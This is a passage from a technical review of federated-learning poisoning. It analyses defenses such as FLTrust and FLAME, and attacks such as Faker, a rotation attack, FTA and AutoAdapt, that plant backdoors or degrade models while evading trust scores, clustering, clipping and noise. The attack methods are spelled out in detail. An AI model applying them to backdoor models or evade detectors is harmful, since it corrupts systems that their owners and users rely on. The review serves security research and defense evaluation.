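subject to a positive cosine between the poisoned model and $w$. Positive multipliers always satisfy this condition. The first sum divided by the denominator is the cosine times the norm of $w$ over the norm of the poisoned model. The paper's text gives that ratio the other way up, which would let $f$ grow without limit. In the version above, doubling all the multipliers leaves $f$ unchanged, which suits a defense that ignores length.

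Solving for millions of multipliers at once is expensive, so the attacker fixes all but one. Write $a$ for $w_j^2$, and let $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ be the sums of $w^2\alpha$, $w^2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha$ over the other parameters. The theorem for FLTrust gives the best remaining multiplier as

$$\alpha_j^* = \frac{a(\beta-\lambda\gamma)+\sqrt{a(\lambda^2+a\beta)(a\gamma^2+\beta)}}{a(\lambda+a\gamma)} .$$

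Setting the derivative of $f$ to zero does lead to this formula, and it is the maximum over positive values. The proof also claims that $f$ is concave, which is false for large $\alpha_j$, but the result doesn't depend on that claim.

For the client vector $(4, 1, 1)$ with the last two multipliers fixed at 1, $a = 16$ and $\lambda = \beta = \gamma = 2$, so the first multiplier is about 0.30 and the client sends $(1.2, 1, 1)$. The poisoned vector's cosine with the server's reference $(2, 2, 2)$ is 0.996, up from 0.82 for the honest vector. A different reference would give a different result, but $f$ contains neither the reference nor any measure of the model's errors, so the search is not directed toward harming the model.

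In the experiments, one layer, such as the output layer, had a variable multiplier, and all the other layers shared a fixed one. Computing the attack on FLTrust took 0.015 to 0.03 seconds. Giving every parameter its own multiplier took up to 8.7 seconds and raised FLTrust's error by at most three percentage points.

### Results against FLTrust

Wang, Hu and Zou tested Faker on seven datasets and eight aggregation rules, including plain averaging as a baseline. In the main tests, 100 clients took part in every round, and each held examples of five of the ten classes. FLTrust's root dataset had 100 images from the test data. For comparison, they adapted two older attacks to each defense, one by Fang and colleagues and one by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. The table gives FLTrust's test error under Faker, with the error under the stronger of the older attacks in parentheses.

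| FLTrust test error (%) | No attack | 1% malicious | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 | 10 (6) | 41 (6) | 90 (9) | 90 (8) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17 | 19 (17) | 21 (18) | 55 (23) | 60 (30) |
| CIFAR-10 | 55 | 58 (57) | 67 (65) | 78 (77) | 85 (83) |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Faker did far more damage than the older attacks once 10% of clients were malicious, but on CIFAR-10 it was barely stronger. Neither a single malicious client nor 20 malicious clients attacking in only one round raised the error by more than three points, although the paper presents both cases as strengths of the attack.

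The experiments on the other four datasets used five clients, one of them malicious. FLTrust's error rose from 78% to 99% on CIFAR-100 and from 61% to 99% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It rose from 26% to 34% on skin images and from 45% to 64% on Reuters news articles. On the Reuters articles, the older attacks did as well as Faker.

The paper also reports a success rate of 100% for Faker against every defense. For FLTrust, success means the server accepted every malicious submission in the round, a test that an honest client with a positive trust score would also pass. The older attacks also scored 100% against FLTrust on the three datasets in the table, including MNIST, where they did no damage.

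### Whole models and updates

FLTrust scores the update $u = w - G$, where $G$ is the global model. One round of training usually changes a model by a small fraction of its norm, so the cosine similarity between whole models from the same round is close to 1, and a similarity test on them can detect very little.

Suppose the global model is $(3, 4, 12)$ and the server update is $(0.1, 0.2, -0.2)$, which has norm 0.3. A client whose honest update equals the server's has the local model $(3.1, 4.2, 11.8)$. An attacker multiplies the third parameter of that model by 1.5 in one case and by 0.5 in another. The last column assumes that the server rescales whole models to the norm of its own model.

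| Multiplier | Cosine of the whole models | Update | Cosine with the server update | Distance from $G$ if the server rescales whole models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.99 | $(0.1, 0.2, 5.7)$ | $-0.64$ | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | $(0.1, 0.2, -6.1)$ | 0.69 | 4.25 |

FLTrust as published drops the first of these submissions. It accepts the second but shrinks it to a norm of 0.3, and the shrunken submission moves the third parameter in the same direction as the server's own update. A server that scored whole models would accept both at nearly full weight, and each would pull the global model toward a point 5 to 14 times farther away than the published rule allows.

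It is unclear which version of FLTrust Wang, Hu and Zou ran. They write that the server evaluates the local models it receives, and their attack's own constraint compares whole models, but they link to no code that would settle this. Their results for the older attacks also suggest a rule weaker than the published one. With IID data and 20% malicious clients, those attacks raised FLTrust's error on CIFAR-10 from 41% to about 75%. Cao and colleagues had measured a rise from 18% to 20% under Fang and colleagues' Trim attack, and Mouri and colleagues later found a loss of at most 9.4 points on CIFAR-10 across seven attacks. A weaker network would explain the higher error without an attack, but hardly a jump of 34 points.

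The large errors are even harder to explain for the two-group version of Faker. Multiplying an output layer's weights and biases by one positive number scales all the class scores equally, so the predicted class doesn't change. If the other layers keep a multiplier of 1, the poisoned model classifies every image exactly as the honest model does. Any damage would then have to come from averaging models of different scales and continuing training from the average.

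An attacker could apply the same multipliers to its update instead, and FLTrust should then limit the harm well. Positive multipliers never reverse the direction in which a parameter moves. If the honest update is a single gradient step, $u = -\eta g$, multiplying its entries by $\alpha_j$ changes the client's own loss by about

$$-\eta\sum_j \alpha_j g_j^2 < 0 ,$$

so the update still helps on the client's data. Adam, a widely used training method, also scales each parameter's step by its own positive factor.

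The full solution of Faker's problem is also close to the honest vector. With $v_j = \alpha_j|w_j|$, the objective is the inner product of $v$ with the vector of $|w_j|$, times the inner product of $v$ with the vector of $1/|w_j|$, divided by $\|v\|^2$. The best $v$ bisects the angle between the two vectors. Both have only positive entries, so that angle is less than 90°, and the best $v$ is within 45° of the honest vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

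This argument doesn't replace a test of the attack, but it does mean that Faker gives little reason to call the published FLTrust broken. An attacker could use the same geometry more dangerously by estimating the server update and reversing the part of an honest update perpendicular to it. The honest vector $(4, 1, 1)$ then becomes $(0, 3, 3)$, which has the same norm and the same cosine with the server update $(2, 2, 2)$. Faker cannot produce this vector because its multipliers must be positive.

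The paper's results for norm clipping have a similar problem. Its server discards any model whose norm exceeds the limit or falls below four fifths of it, whereas the usual rule shrinks long updates. More importantly, the limit applies to the whole model rather than to the update. Two models of norm 13 can lie up to 26 apart, so the limit barely restricts the update. Faker raised the error on CIFAR-10 to 90% with 10% malicious clients under this rule, but that is almost no evidence of how it would perform against a server that clips updates.

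### Scoring random or individual parameters

As a remedy, Wang, Hu and Zou propose similarity of partial parameters. After all clients have submitted, the server computes the similarity on a random set of parameters, about half of the total in the tests. The set changes every round, so the attacker cannot tune its submission to it. With this check, FLTrust's error under Faker fell from 90% to 10% on MNIST with 20% malicious clients, from 60% to 18% on Fashion-MNIST and from 85% to 55% on CIFAR-10, which is about the error without an attack.

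It is hard to see why the check works. Dropping one of three coordinates can change a cosine a lot, but the cosine over a random half of 100,000 parameters is typically within a few thousandths of the cosine over all of them if the update is spread evenly. Faker rescales an entire layer, and a random half of the parameters includes about half of that layer.

Wang, Hu and Zou compare the method with a defense that measures each client's error on clean data and rejects clients whose error is abnormal. The two methods' reported errors match to two decimals in all 54 comparisons, which cover six defenses, three datasets and three fractions of malicious clients. This could happen if both methods discarded exactly the malicious clients in every round, but the paper gives no threshold for treating partial similarity as suspicious.

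They did not test an attack adapted to the remedy. They argue that an attacker who tries to guess which parameters the server will choose will guess wrong. But an adaptive attacker doesn't need to guess, because if it spreads its changes evenly and passes the test on all parameters with a small margin, it will almost always pass on a random half too.

Kasyap and Tripathy (2022), in *Hidden Vulnerabilities in Cosine Similarity based Poisoning Defense*, had already attacked the use of cosine scores to measure trust, and Wang, Hu and Zou cite them for the finding that FLTrust's use of cosine similarity is not robust. Kasyap and Tripathy (2024), in *Sine*, turned this weakness into a general framework that can strengthen attacks against many aggregation rules. They report that it raises the impact of poisoning attacks by 20–30% and keeps the model from converging. The attacker adapts to cosine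 similarity itself rather than to one particular server.

In Kasyap and Tripathy's defense, FL Trusted Coordinates, the server selects trusted coordinates within the updates and combines them according to how their direction and size change relative to a trusted update. They report that it limits the impact of attacks, including adaptive ones, to 2–4%.

Checking each coordinate separately fixes the weakness shown in the three-parameter example, because an attacker can no longer offset a bad value in one coordinate with good values in others. But it also relies much more on the trusted data. If the entries of two updates behave like correlated normal variables, a cosine of 0.4 between them means their signs agree in only about 63% of coordinates. A strict sign test would then discard more than a third of an honest client's update, and even more for clients with unusual data.

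### FLTrust in tests from 2026

Mouri and colleagues tested FLTrust in eight combinations of dataset and network, with 20% malicious clients. Of the nine defenses they tested, it was the only one, apart from plain averaging, that consistently withstood their strongest attack. FLTrust lost at most 12.3 points of main-task accuracy in any combination. That loss came from Min-Max, an older attack that moves malicious updates as far from the honest average as it can while keeping them about as close to honest updates as those are to one another. On EMNIST with 50,000 clients and 500 sampled per round, FLTrust lost at most 6.9 points.

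Without an attack, FLTrust was less accurate than plain averaging on CIFAR-10, at 80.2% versus 86.5%. Under the worst attack tested on each rule, accuracy was about 71% with FLTrust and 10% with plain averaging.

None of these attackers had adapted to FLTrust. The comparison included Fang and colleagues' attack, which is built around the server's aggregation rule, but Mouri and colleagues did not run it against FLTrust. Their results therefore show that FLTrust stops attacks that many other defenses let through, but not how well it withstands an attacker who knows how it works.

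*FoggyTrust* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical extension of FLTrust, mainly criticizes the root dataset. When clients' data differ widely, a small root dataset may not represent them all, which makes the trust scores brittle. Cao and colleagues' tests with skewed root datasets support this objection.

FLTrust had better conditions in the October 2026 test by Perifanis and Pavlidis. Their server had already trained the classifier centrally on clean data before the clients took over training its last layer, so it could easily keep some of that data as a root dataset.

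Besides the backdoor, they tested an attack in which malicious clients relabeled every drawing of a circle as a donut. With three malicious clients, who held 64% of the circles in the training data, the model labeled 12.6% of circles as donuts under plain averaging and 0.8% under FLTrust, close to the 0.6% without an attack. In a separate run, five malicious clients held only 21% of the circles, and the relabeling had no effect under either rule. When all ten clients were malicious, FLTrust gave no protection and the model labeled 97.8% of circles as donuts.

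In Perifanis and Pavlidis's backdoor test with five malicious clients, trust scores cut the malicious share of the total weight from 50% to 27%, but backdoor accuracy fell much further, to about an eighth of its level under plain averaging. They infer that setting all updates to the same length also matters. Their experiments favored the defense because the root dataset came from the same source as the test images and because clients could change only the last layer, which limited a backdoor to features the model already computed. They ran each configuration only once.

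These attackers were not adaptive either, as Perifanis and Pavlidis point out. The malicious clients only trained on poisoned data and earned an average trust score of 0.16, against 0.43 for honest ones. The formula for the sideways push gives a rough estimate of what adaptation could add. With five malicious clients among ten, a score of 0.16 allows a push of about 0.27 times the server update's norm. Five attackers who knew the server update could raise their score to 0.55 by mixing in more of its direction. This would increase the push to about 0.47 times the norm, which is 1.75 times as large, in every round. Even without this increase, the model's backdoor accuracy was still rising when training stopped. Perifanis and Pavlidis plan to test attackers who shape their updates to resemble honest ones.

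## FLAME: clustering, clipping and noise against aligned backdoors

Clustering defenses don't need FLTrust's root dataset, but an attacker can evade them by making its updates resemble honest ones. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) therefore combined clustering with norm clipping and random noise in *FLAME*, a defense against backdoors. They assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients and knows how the server works.

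### Three steps in each round

Clustering sorts points into groups that lie close together. K-means, a common method, needs the number of groups in advance. Some earlier defenses used it to split clients' models into two groups and dropped the smaller one. An attacker can exploit this by having some of its clients send random models as decoys while the others send backdoored ones. The decoys may fill the small group by themselves, leaving the backdoored models in the large group with the honest ones. Density-based clustering doesn't need a preset number of groups. It joins points that lie close enough together and labels points outside the dense regions as outliers.

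With $n$ clients in the round, the server proceeds as follows:

1. It computes the cosine distance, $1-\cos(u_i,u_j)$, for every pair of clients and passes the distances to HDBSCAN, a density-based method. It sets the minimum cluster size to $n/2+1$, so there can be only one cluster, and drops every client outside it.
2. It takes the median norm $S$ of all $n$ updates, including the dropped ones, and clips the accepted updates to $S$.
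3. It averages the $L$ accepted updates and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\lambda S$ to every parameter. The factor $\lambda$ is 0.001 for images and word prediction, and 0.01 for detecting network intrusions.

In one formula,

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} u_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{S}{\|u_i\|}\Big) + N\big(0,(\lambda S)^2\big).$$

HDBSCAN starts with every client on its own and joins the closest ones first. Among the groups that contain more than half of the clients, it keeps the one with the most even density. Suppose five honest updates point at angles of 0°, 3°, 6°, 9° and 12°, and three malicious ones at 60°, 63° and 66°. Neighbors within each group join at a cosine distance of 0.0014, but the two groups join only at 0.33. A cluster needs at least five members, so the honest updates form the cluster and the server drops the rest. If the malicious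 updates had pointed at 15°, 18° and 21°, all eight would have joined at 0.0014 and the server would have accepted them all. With these settings, an update only needs to be close to one member of the cluster, so a chain of intermediate updates can connect a distant one to it.

Nguyen and colleagues describe comparing updates, but their pseudocode compares whole local models. As with Faker, this difference matters. For example, their argument that scaling an update cannot change its cosine distances holds only when the updates themselves are compared.

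### What the noise can do

The value of $\lambda$ comes from differential privacy, a framework for hiding whether a dataset contains a particular record. A random procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set $R$ of results,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_1)\in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_2)\in R]+\delta .$$

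Nguyen and colleagues take one dataset to be clean and the other poisoned. If both produce nearly the same models, the backdoor has had no effect. The standard formula for the noise is then

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}} .$$

This reasoning needs a small $\varepsilon$, but FLAME's is 395 for intrusion detection, 3,705 for images and 4,191 for word prediction. Since $e^{395}$ is more than $10^{171}$, the inequality allows a result that is practically impossible on clean data to be certain on poisoned data. The theorem that such a model is "backdoor-free" therefore guarantees nothing at these settings, and the evidence for the noise is experimental.

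In one of those experiments, 40 of the 100 clients in each round tried to make an intrusion detector for smart-home devices treat malware traffic as normal. Without clustering or clipping, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 left backdoor accuracy at 100%. Raising the standard deviation to 0.08 cut backdoor accuracy to 3.5% but also cut main-task accuracy from 100% to 66.7%. After clustering and clipping, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced backdoor accuracy to 0% and kept main-task accuracy at 100%.

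Small amounts of noise probably do so little alone because they are spread across so many parameters. The CIFAR-10 model has about 2.7 million parameters, so the whole noise vector is about $0.001\times\sqrt{2{,}700{,}000}\approx 1.6$ times as long as the clipping limit, but its typical size along any one fixed direction is only 0.001 of the limit. A single malicious client among 100 accepted ones can move the model by 0.01 of the limit in a direction of its choice, which is ten times as much. The noise therefore cannot cancel a backdoor directly, and can only help if random changes to all parameters disturb the backdoor more than the main task.

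### The authors' own adaptive tests

FLAME did well against existing attacks. On CIFAR-10, with 20 of 100 clients malicious, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack with an anomaly term in its loss reached a backdoor accuracy of 81.9% without a defense and 0% with FLAME. Main-task accuracy under FLAME was 91.9%, compared with 92.2% without an attack. FLAME reduced the backdoor accuracy of Wang and colleagues' edge-case attack from 42.8% to 4.0%, but main-task accuracy fell by five points.

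Nguyen and colleagues then tested three attacks that exploit knowledge of the defense, all on the intrusion-detection data. The first attack planted several backdoors at once to confuse the clustering. Forty of 100 clients were malicious and split into one, two, four or eight groups, each with its own backdoor. In another run, every malicious client planted four backdoors. Backdoor accuracy was 0% in every run. The reported rates for the first experiment imply that the server rejected 42 updates, all 40 malicious ones and two honest ones. This attack would cause problems for K-means, but FLAME's majority rule should resist it easily, because dividing the malicious clients into smaller groups does not bring them closer to the honest ones.

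The second was to add random noise to the poisoned models so that their cosine distances changed. It also left backdoor accuracy at 0%.

The third test, called model alignment, targeted the clustering more directly. Eighty of the 200 clients were malicious, and each of them mixed a random share of poisoned examples, between 5% and 20%, into its training data. This was meant to make the malicious models differ from the honest ones by varying amounts and fill the gap between the two groups.

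| Model alignment attack | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy | Malicious clients accepted, of 80 | Honest clients accepted, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering alone | 100% | 92.0% | 80 | about 40 |
| Full FLAME | 0% | 100% | about 75 | about 40 |

The last two columns are calculated from the paper's detection rates. The paper defines "true positive rate" as the share of rejected models that were malicious, not the share of attackers caught, and reports 5.68% for the full defense. The defense caught about five of the 80 attackers, or 6%.

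The clustering was worse than no clustering here because it kept nearly all the attackers and rejected two thirds of the honest clients, raising the malicious share from 40% of all clients to 67% of the accepted ones. Clipping and noise must have produced the good result in the second row.

How they did so is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise with averaging out the attack, which had weakened as the malicious updates moved closer to honest ones. But 75 malicious clients among about 112 accepted can together push the model in one direction by up to 0.67 of the clipping limit, while the noise in that direction is about 0.01 of the limit. Honest clients could not cancel a push of that size either. By the inequality for norm clipping, each would have to push back by twice the limit, and the server would clip such an update.

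The attackers probably used little of their allowance for the backdoor, because at least 80% of each one's training data was clean and most of its update served the ordinary task. The test description also doesn't give the number of rounds, and a backdoor that fails after one clipped round may succeed after 50. The result is good evidence that clipping and noise can stop a weak backdoor after the filter has failed, but an attacker who optimized its updates against FLAME could do much better than one who only varied the amount of poisoned data.

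### Rotating a poisoned update into the cluster

Yang and colleagues ran such an optimization. Their attacker starts with a poisoned update $g^p$, trained on data of which half carries a small rectangle of pixels and the attacker's label, and scaled up as in model replacement. It then changes the update in four steps:

1. It shortens $g^p$ to fit the clipping limit, which it estimates from the updates it can see or compute.
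2. It averages honest updates into a reference $g^b$, using clean updates from its own clients if it cannot see the others.
3. It moves the poisoned update toward the reference and restores its length:
$$g^u = g^p + \gamma\,(g^b-g^p), \qquad g^c = \frac{\|g^p\|}{\|g^u\|}\,g^u .$$
4. It looks for the smallest $\gamma$ at which the largest cosine distance between $g^c$ and any honest update is no greater than the largest distance between two honest updates. The attacker finds it with the same halving search as in the attack on norm clipping, in at most five trials.

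A small $\gamma$ preserves more of the backdoor. The condition in step 4 is stricter than FLAME's, because an update only has to be near one member of the cluster for HDBSCAN to include it.

A simple model shows how much of the backdoor can survive. Suppose all updates have the same length, any two honest ones have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, and the poisoned update starts out perpendicular to all of them. Each honest update then has a cosine of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with the direction that honest clients share. A malicious update passes if it has the same cosine with that direction, which leaves a share

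$$\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

of its length for the backdoor. At $\rho=0.8$ that is 45%, and at $\rho=0.2$ it is 89%.

Each honest update also has an individual part of this size, but these parts point in different directions and mostly cancel in the average. The malicious clients all push in the direction of the backdoor, so with 10% of clients malicious and $\rho=0.2$, they move the model that way by 0.089 of the clipping limit per round. No single update looks unusual, so comparing pairs of updates cannot reveal the coordination unless the server also checks whether a group of clients is suspiciously similar.

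The table shows backdoor accuracy under FLAME after 200 rounds. The malicious fractions are shares of all clients. There were apparently 50 clients, so 2% is a single client. The baseline is the distributed backdoor attack, in which each malicious client trains on one quarter of the pixel pattern and the goal is for the final model to respond to the whole pattern.

| Backdoor accuracy (%) | Malicious | Distributed backdoor | Adapted to FLAME, honest updates known | Adapted to FLAME, own clean data only | Defense and honest updates unknown |
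|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 2% | 2 | 61 | 57 | 43 |
| | 10% | 1 | 95 | 90 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 2% | 3 | 65 | 53 | 48 |
| | 10% | 18 | 79 | 79 | 54 |
| FEMNIST, non-IID | 2% | 20 | 64 | 60 | 51 |
| | 10% | 31 | 92 | 86 | 82 |

Under the adapted attacks, main-task accuracy stayed within four points of its level without an attack. The distributed backdoor lowered it more, from 92% to 85% on Fashion-MNIST.

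The attacker in the last column does not know which rule the server uses. It keeps the Euclidean distance between its updates and honest ones within the range seen among honest updates, which it estimates from its own clean updates. On Fashion-MNIST with 10% malicious clients, this attack still reached 77% backdoor accuracy. Knowing the defense helped, but most of the attack's success came from staying close to honest updates by a generic measure.

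The comparison with the distributed backdoor probably exaggerates the effect of the rotation. Yang and colleagues train on the whole pattern and scale up their updates, while the baseline splits the pattern. They don't run their backdoor against FLAME without the rotation, or against plain averaging, so the table shows that the backdoor got past FLAME but not how much of the increase came from each change.

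### Which version of FLAME they attacked

The main text of Yang and colleagues' paper describes FLAME as clipping followed by clustering and leaves out the noise. The pseudocode in the appendix follows FLAME's original order and adds noise, but the paper gives no value for its standard deviation. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the experiments included noise, or how much.

The two descriptions also differ on clipping. In the main text, the limit is the median norm of the clients' updates, as in the original. In the appendix, the server uses the distance between the global model and each client's gradient. This looks like a slip in adapting the original pseudocode, where clients send whole models and the distance from the global model is the norm of the update. Taken literally, the appendix's rule would nearly disable clipping. Suppose the global model has norm 10, honest updates have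 norm 0.3, a malicious one has norm 3, and all the updates are perpendicular to the global model. FLAME as published shortens the malicious update tenfold. The appendix's rule shortens it by 4%, because its distance from the global model is 10.44 and the median distance is 10.004.

Nguyen and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues claimed to bypass FLAME in a 2022 paper on federated learning with graph networks, but had implemented only FLAME's clustering step. Xu and colleagues later corrected the claim.

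The attack on FLAME shows convincingly that clustering by cosine distance doesn't keep out an aligned backdoor, even from a single malicious client. If the server clipped to the median norm, as the main text describes, the attack also shows that clipping at that level was too weak to stop the backdoor. This fits the earlier results for clipping against stamped patterns that honest data never contradicts. Despite what its table suggests, the attack doesn't show that the published defense, which also adds noise, fails.

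Adding the noise would probably not have stopped the backdoor. At the published level for images, the noise along the backdoor's direction is 0.001 of the clipping limit, about a ninetieth of the push in the example above. A server could add much more noise, but in the intrusion-detection test, noise strong enough to remove the backdoor by itself (a standard deviation of 0.10) cut main-task accuracy from 100% to 54.2%. The missing experiment would send the same rotated updates for 200 rounds to a server that runs all three steps with the published $\lambda$.

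### When honest clients disagree

The formula $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ predicts that clustering should weaken on non-IID data, because honest updates agree less and leave the attacker more room. FEMNIST, the non-IID dataset in the table, was the easiest target for the distributed backdoor. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern with other attacks. FLAME filtered out three older attacks and a simple baseline on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but did little against them on FEMNIST and Tiny ImageNet. The paper attributes this weakness to the low cosine similarity between honest updates when clients hold very different data.

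FTA changes the trigger instead of the update. A stamped square is a new feature for the model, and learning it changes the weights in ways that honest training does not. FTA instead uses a small generator network to draw a different faint pattern on each image. In every round, the malicious client first holds the global model fixed and trains the generator until the altered images look like the target class to that model. It then holds the generator fixed and trains the model on clean and altered images. Because the altered images already share internal features with the target class, the model needs only a small change to misclassify them, and the update stays close to an honest one.

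With one malicious client among the ten sampled in each attack round, backdoor accuracy under FLAME passed 99% on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet within 50 rounds. Qiao and colleagues call the attack adaptive because the generator adapts to the changing global model. By the definition used here it is defense-agnostic, since the attacker does not need to know the aggregation rule, and this makes the result worse for FLAME. However, Qiao and colleagues also describe FLAME mainly as a clustering step, so the same doubt about the noise applies.

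Nguyen and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion about FLAME on non-IID data. They split CIFAR-10 more and more unevenly, until each client held images of only one class. The clustering stopped detecting the poisoned models, but backdoor accuracy stayed at 0% and main-task accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. Two differences may explain the contrast with FTA. Nguyen and colleagues report results for a round in which the global model was close to convergence, whereas Qiao and colleagues attacked repeatedly. The image backdoors in the FLAME experiments also relabeled a whole ordinary class, which honest clients' data contradicts. This second difference cannot be the whole explanation, because FLAME also stopped an edge-case backdoor at every degree of unevenness tested.

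### A newer clustering defense

Later clustering defenses try to keep more of the honest updates that FLAME discards. In *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026), the server has at least two clients known to be honest. It projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, and uses the distance between two trusted clients' updates to set how close points must be to share a cluster. After a first round of clustering, a small generator network creates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. These points connect the cluster to honest updates that the first round treated as outliers, so that a second round can include them.

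Zhang and colleagues test dynamic poisoning, in which each malicious client decides in every round whether to attack or behave honestly. They report better accuracy than competing defenses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MIND, a news recommendation dataset, with both few and many malicious clients. The attackers aim to ruin the global model rather than plant a backdoor, and the threat model assumes they do not know the aggregation rule. This switching makes the number of attackers in each round unpredictable, but the clients aren't adapting to the defense.

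An attacker who knew the rule could exploit the projection by having two of its clients send decoys, long updates in two perpendicular directions that would dominate the variation the server measures. The server would then keep only those two directions and discard the decoys as outliers. A backdoor in any other direction, shared by the attacker's remaining clients, would almost disappear in the projection. Clipping all updates to a common norm before the projection would make this harder, though decoys could still dominate if the differences among honest updates were spread over many directions.

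## Training a poisoned update to satisfy several detectors at once

Yang and colleagues' attack on FLAME trains the poisoned update first, then rotates it until it passes one test. A server can test several properties of an update, such as its length, its direction and the changes in each layer, and a rotation that helps the update pass one test may make it fail another. The attacker can instead train the update to pass these tests together.

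### One weight for every test

Bagdasaryan and colleagues add the server's own test to the attacker's training loss, $\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$, as the term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$. In this method, called constrain-and-scale, the attacker stops training once the backdoor loss is low enough and then scales up the update, as in model replacement. For a server that checks the cosine similarity between each submitted model $L$ and the global model $G$, they set $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}} = 1-\cos(L,G)$. On next-word prediction, this gave higher backdoor accuracy than train-and-scale, which trains without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ and then scales the update to the server's limit. Train-and-scale works better when the server checks only the update's norm, because training without the extra term already enlarges the weights that matter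 most to the backdoor.

Dividing the loss by $\alpha$ shows what the attacker has to choose:

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\alpha} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}} .$$

The weight on the server's test stays fixed throughout training. It is 0.11 at $\alpha = 0.9$, 2.3 at $\alpha = 0.3$ and 9 at $\alpha = 0.1$. The update fails the test if the weight is too small, and the backdoor becomes less effective if it is too large. The attacker can find a good value only by training several models and comparing them.

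The loss also pulls the measurement toward a single value, even though the server accepts a range of values to allow for differences between honest clients. The pull continues after the update falls within that range, which weakens the backdoor without helping the update pass. With several tests, the attacker has to add their measures together, and any measure with a small numerical scale has little effect on training.

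*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) reports an EMNIST experiment in which the attacker tried weights $\alpha$ of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, where 1 removes the evasion term. Backdoor accuracy stayed at about 7% or less, and the three lower weights changed it by at most two percentage points in either direction compared with a weight of 1. The defense may be strong, but this test is weak evidence of that because the evasion term made so little difference.

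### AutoAdapt: a separate weight for each limit

Krauß, König and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, replace the fixed weight with an optimization method called AutoAdapt. (They swap the names of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' two methods, so "train-and-scale" in their paper means the loss above.) In each round, the attacker does the following:

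1. Its clients train clean models on their own data and measure everything that the server measures.
2. The lowest and highest values of each metric become the range that a poisoned model must stay within. The clients share these ranges with one another.
3. Each client trains a poisoned model without constraints for most of its epochs. Little of the data is poisoned, so this model develops in roughly the same direction as a clean one.
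4. For the last few epochs, the client trains under the constraints.
5. It submits the candidate that violates the fewest limits. Among equals, it takes the one with the smallest total penalty.

A range $a \le m \le b$ for a metric $m$ becomes two constraints, $a-m\le 0$ and $m-b\le 0$. Write $h_j$ for the left-hand side of constraint $j$, so that a positive $h_j$ means a violation, and $f$ for the loss on ordinary and backdoor examples. The client minimizes

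$$f + \frac{1}{2\rho}\sum_j\Big[\max(0,\ \mu_j+\rho h_j)^2-\mu_j^2\Big].$$

Constraint $j$ has weight $\max(0, \mu_j+\rho h_j)$ in the gradient of this expression. Each $\mu_j$ starts at zero. After every optimization step, the client adds $\rho h_j$ to $\mu_j$ if the model still violates the constraint, and resets $\mu_j$ to zero if it doesn't. The weight on a constraint keeps growing while the model violates it, and a satisfied constraint has no effect. The client sets $\rho$ once, so that the penalty and $f$ are equally large when the constraints switch on, and caps $\rho$ at 10.

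The method is a version of the augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique for constrained optimization. Raising a single penalty weight until the model satisfies every constraint would be simpler, but a very large weight makes the loss so sensitive to tiny parameter changes that training becomes unstable.

### An example with two metrics

Suppose the server checks an update's length $n$ and its cosine distance $c$ from some reference. Clean training gives the attacker lengths between 2 and 3 and distances between 0.2 and 0.3. Poisoned training without constraints would end at $n=5$ and $c=0.5$, and moving away from that point costs the attacker

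$$f=\tfrac12(n-5)^2+5(c-0.5)^2 .$$

An attacker using constrain-and-scale might naturally pull both metrics toward the middle of their ranges, with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}=(n-2.5)^2+(c-0.25)^2$. At $\alpha=0.3$, the update has a length of 2.94, which passes, but a distance of 0.42, which doesn't. The distance falls to the limit of 0.3 only when $\alpha$ is about 0.048, so an attacker who tried every $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 would fail each time. At 0.048, the length is 2.56, much shorter than necessary, and the attacker's loss is 3.17.

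The next table shows how the weights of the augmented Lagrangian change on the same problem, with $\rho=10$ and $f$ plus the penalty fully minimized in each round. Only the upper limits matter here.

| Round | Length (limit 3) | Weight on length | Cosine distance (limit 0.3) | Weight on distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.18 | 1.82 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 1.98 | 0.35 | 1.50 |
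| 3 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.31 | 1.88 |

The update settles at a length of 3 and a distance of 0.3, with a loss of 2.2. The attacker doesn't have to choose a weight and keeps all the length the server allows.

In this example, both weights need to stay at about 2 to keep the backdoor from pulling the update out of range. AutoAdapt resets a weight to zero as soon as the model moves inside the range, so the model can drift out again. Krauß and colleagues justify the reset by a condition for optimal solutions, but that condition requires a zero weight only when the metric ends up strictly inside its range. When the backdoor pushes a metric against a limit, the metric normally ends up exactly on that limit. In one of their runs, the cosine metric crossed its upper limit again a few epochs later, and the method pushed it back.

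They also observed that adapted models cluster near the edges of the ranges. A server could look for this pattern, so they suggest giving each malicious client a slightly different range.

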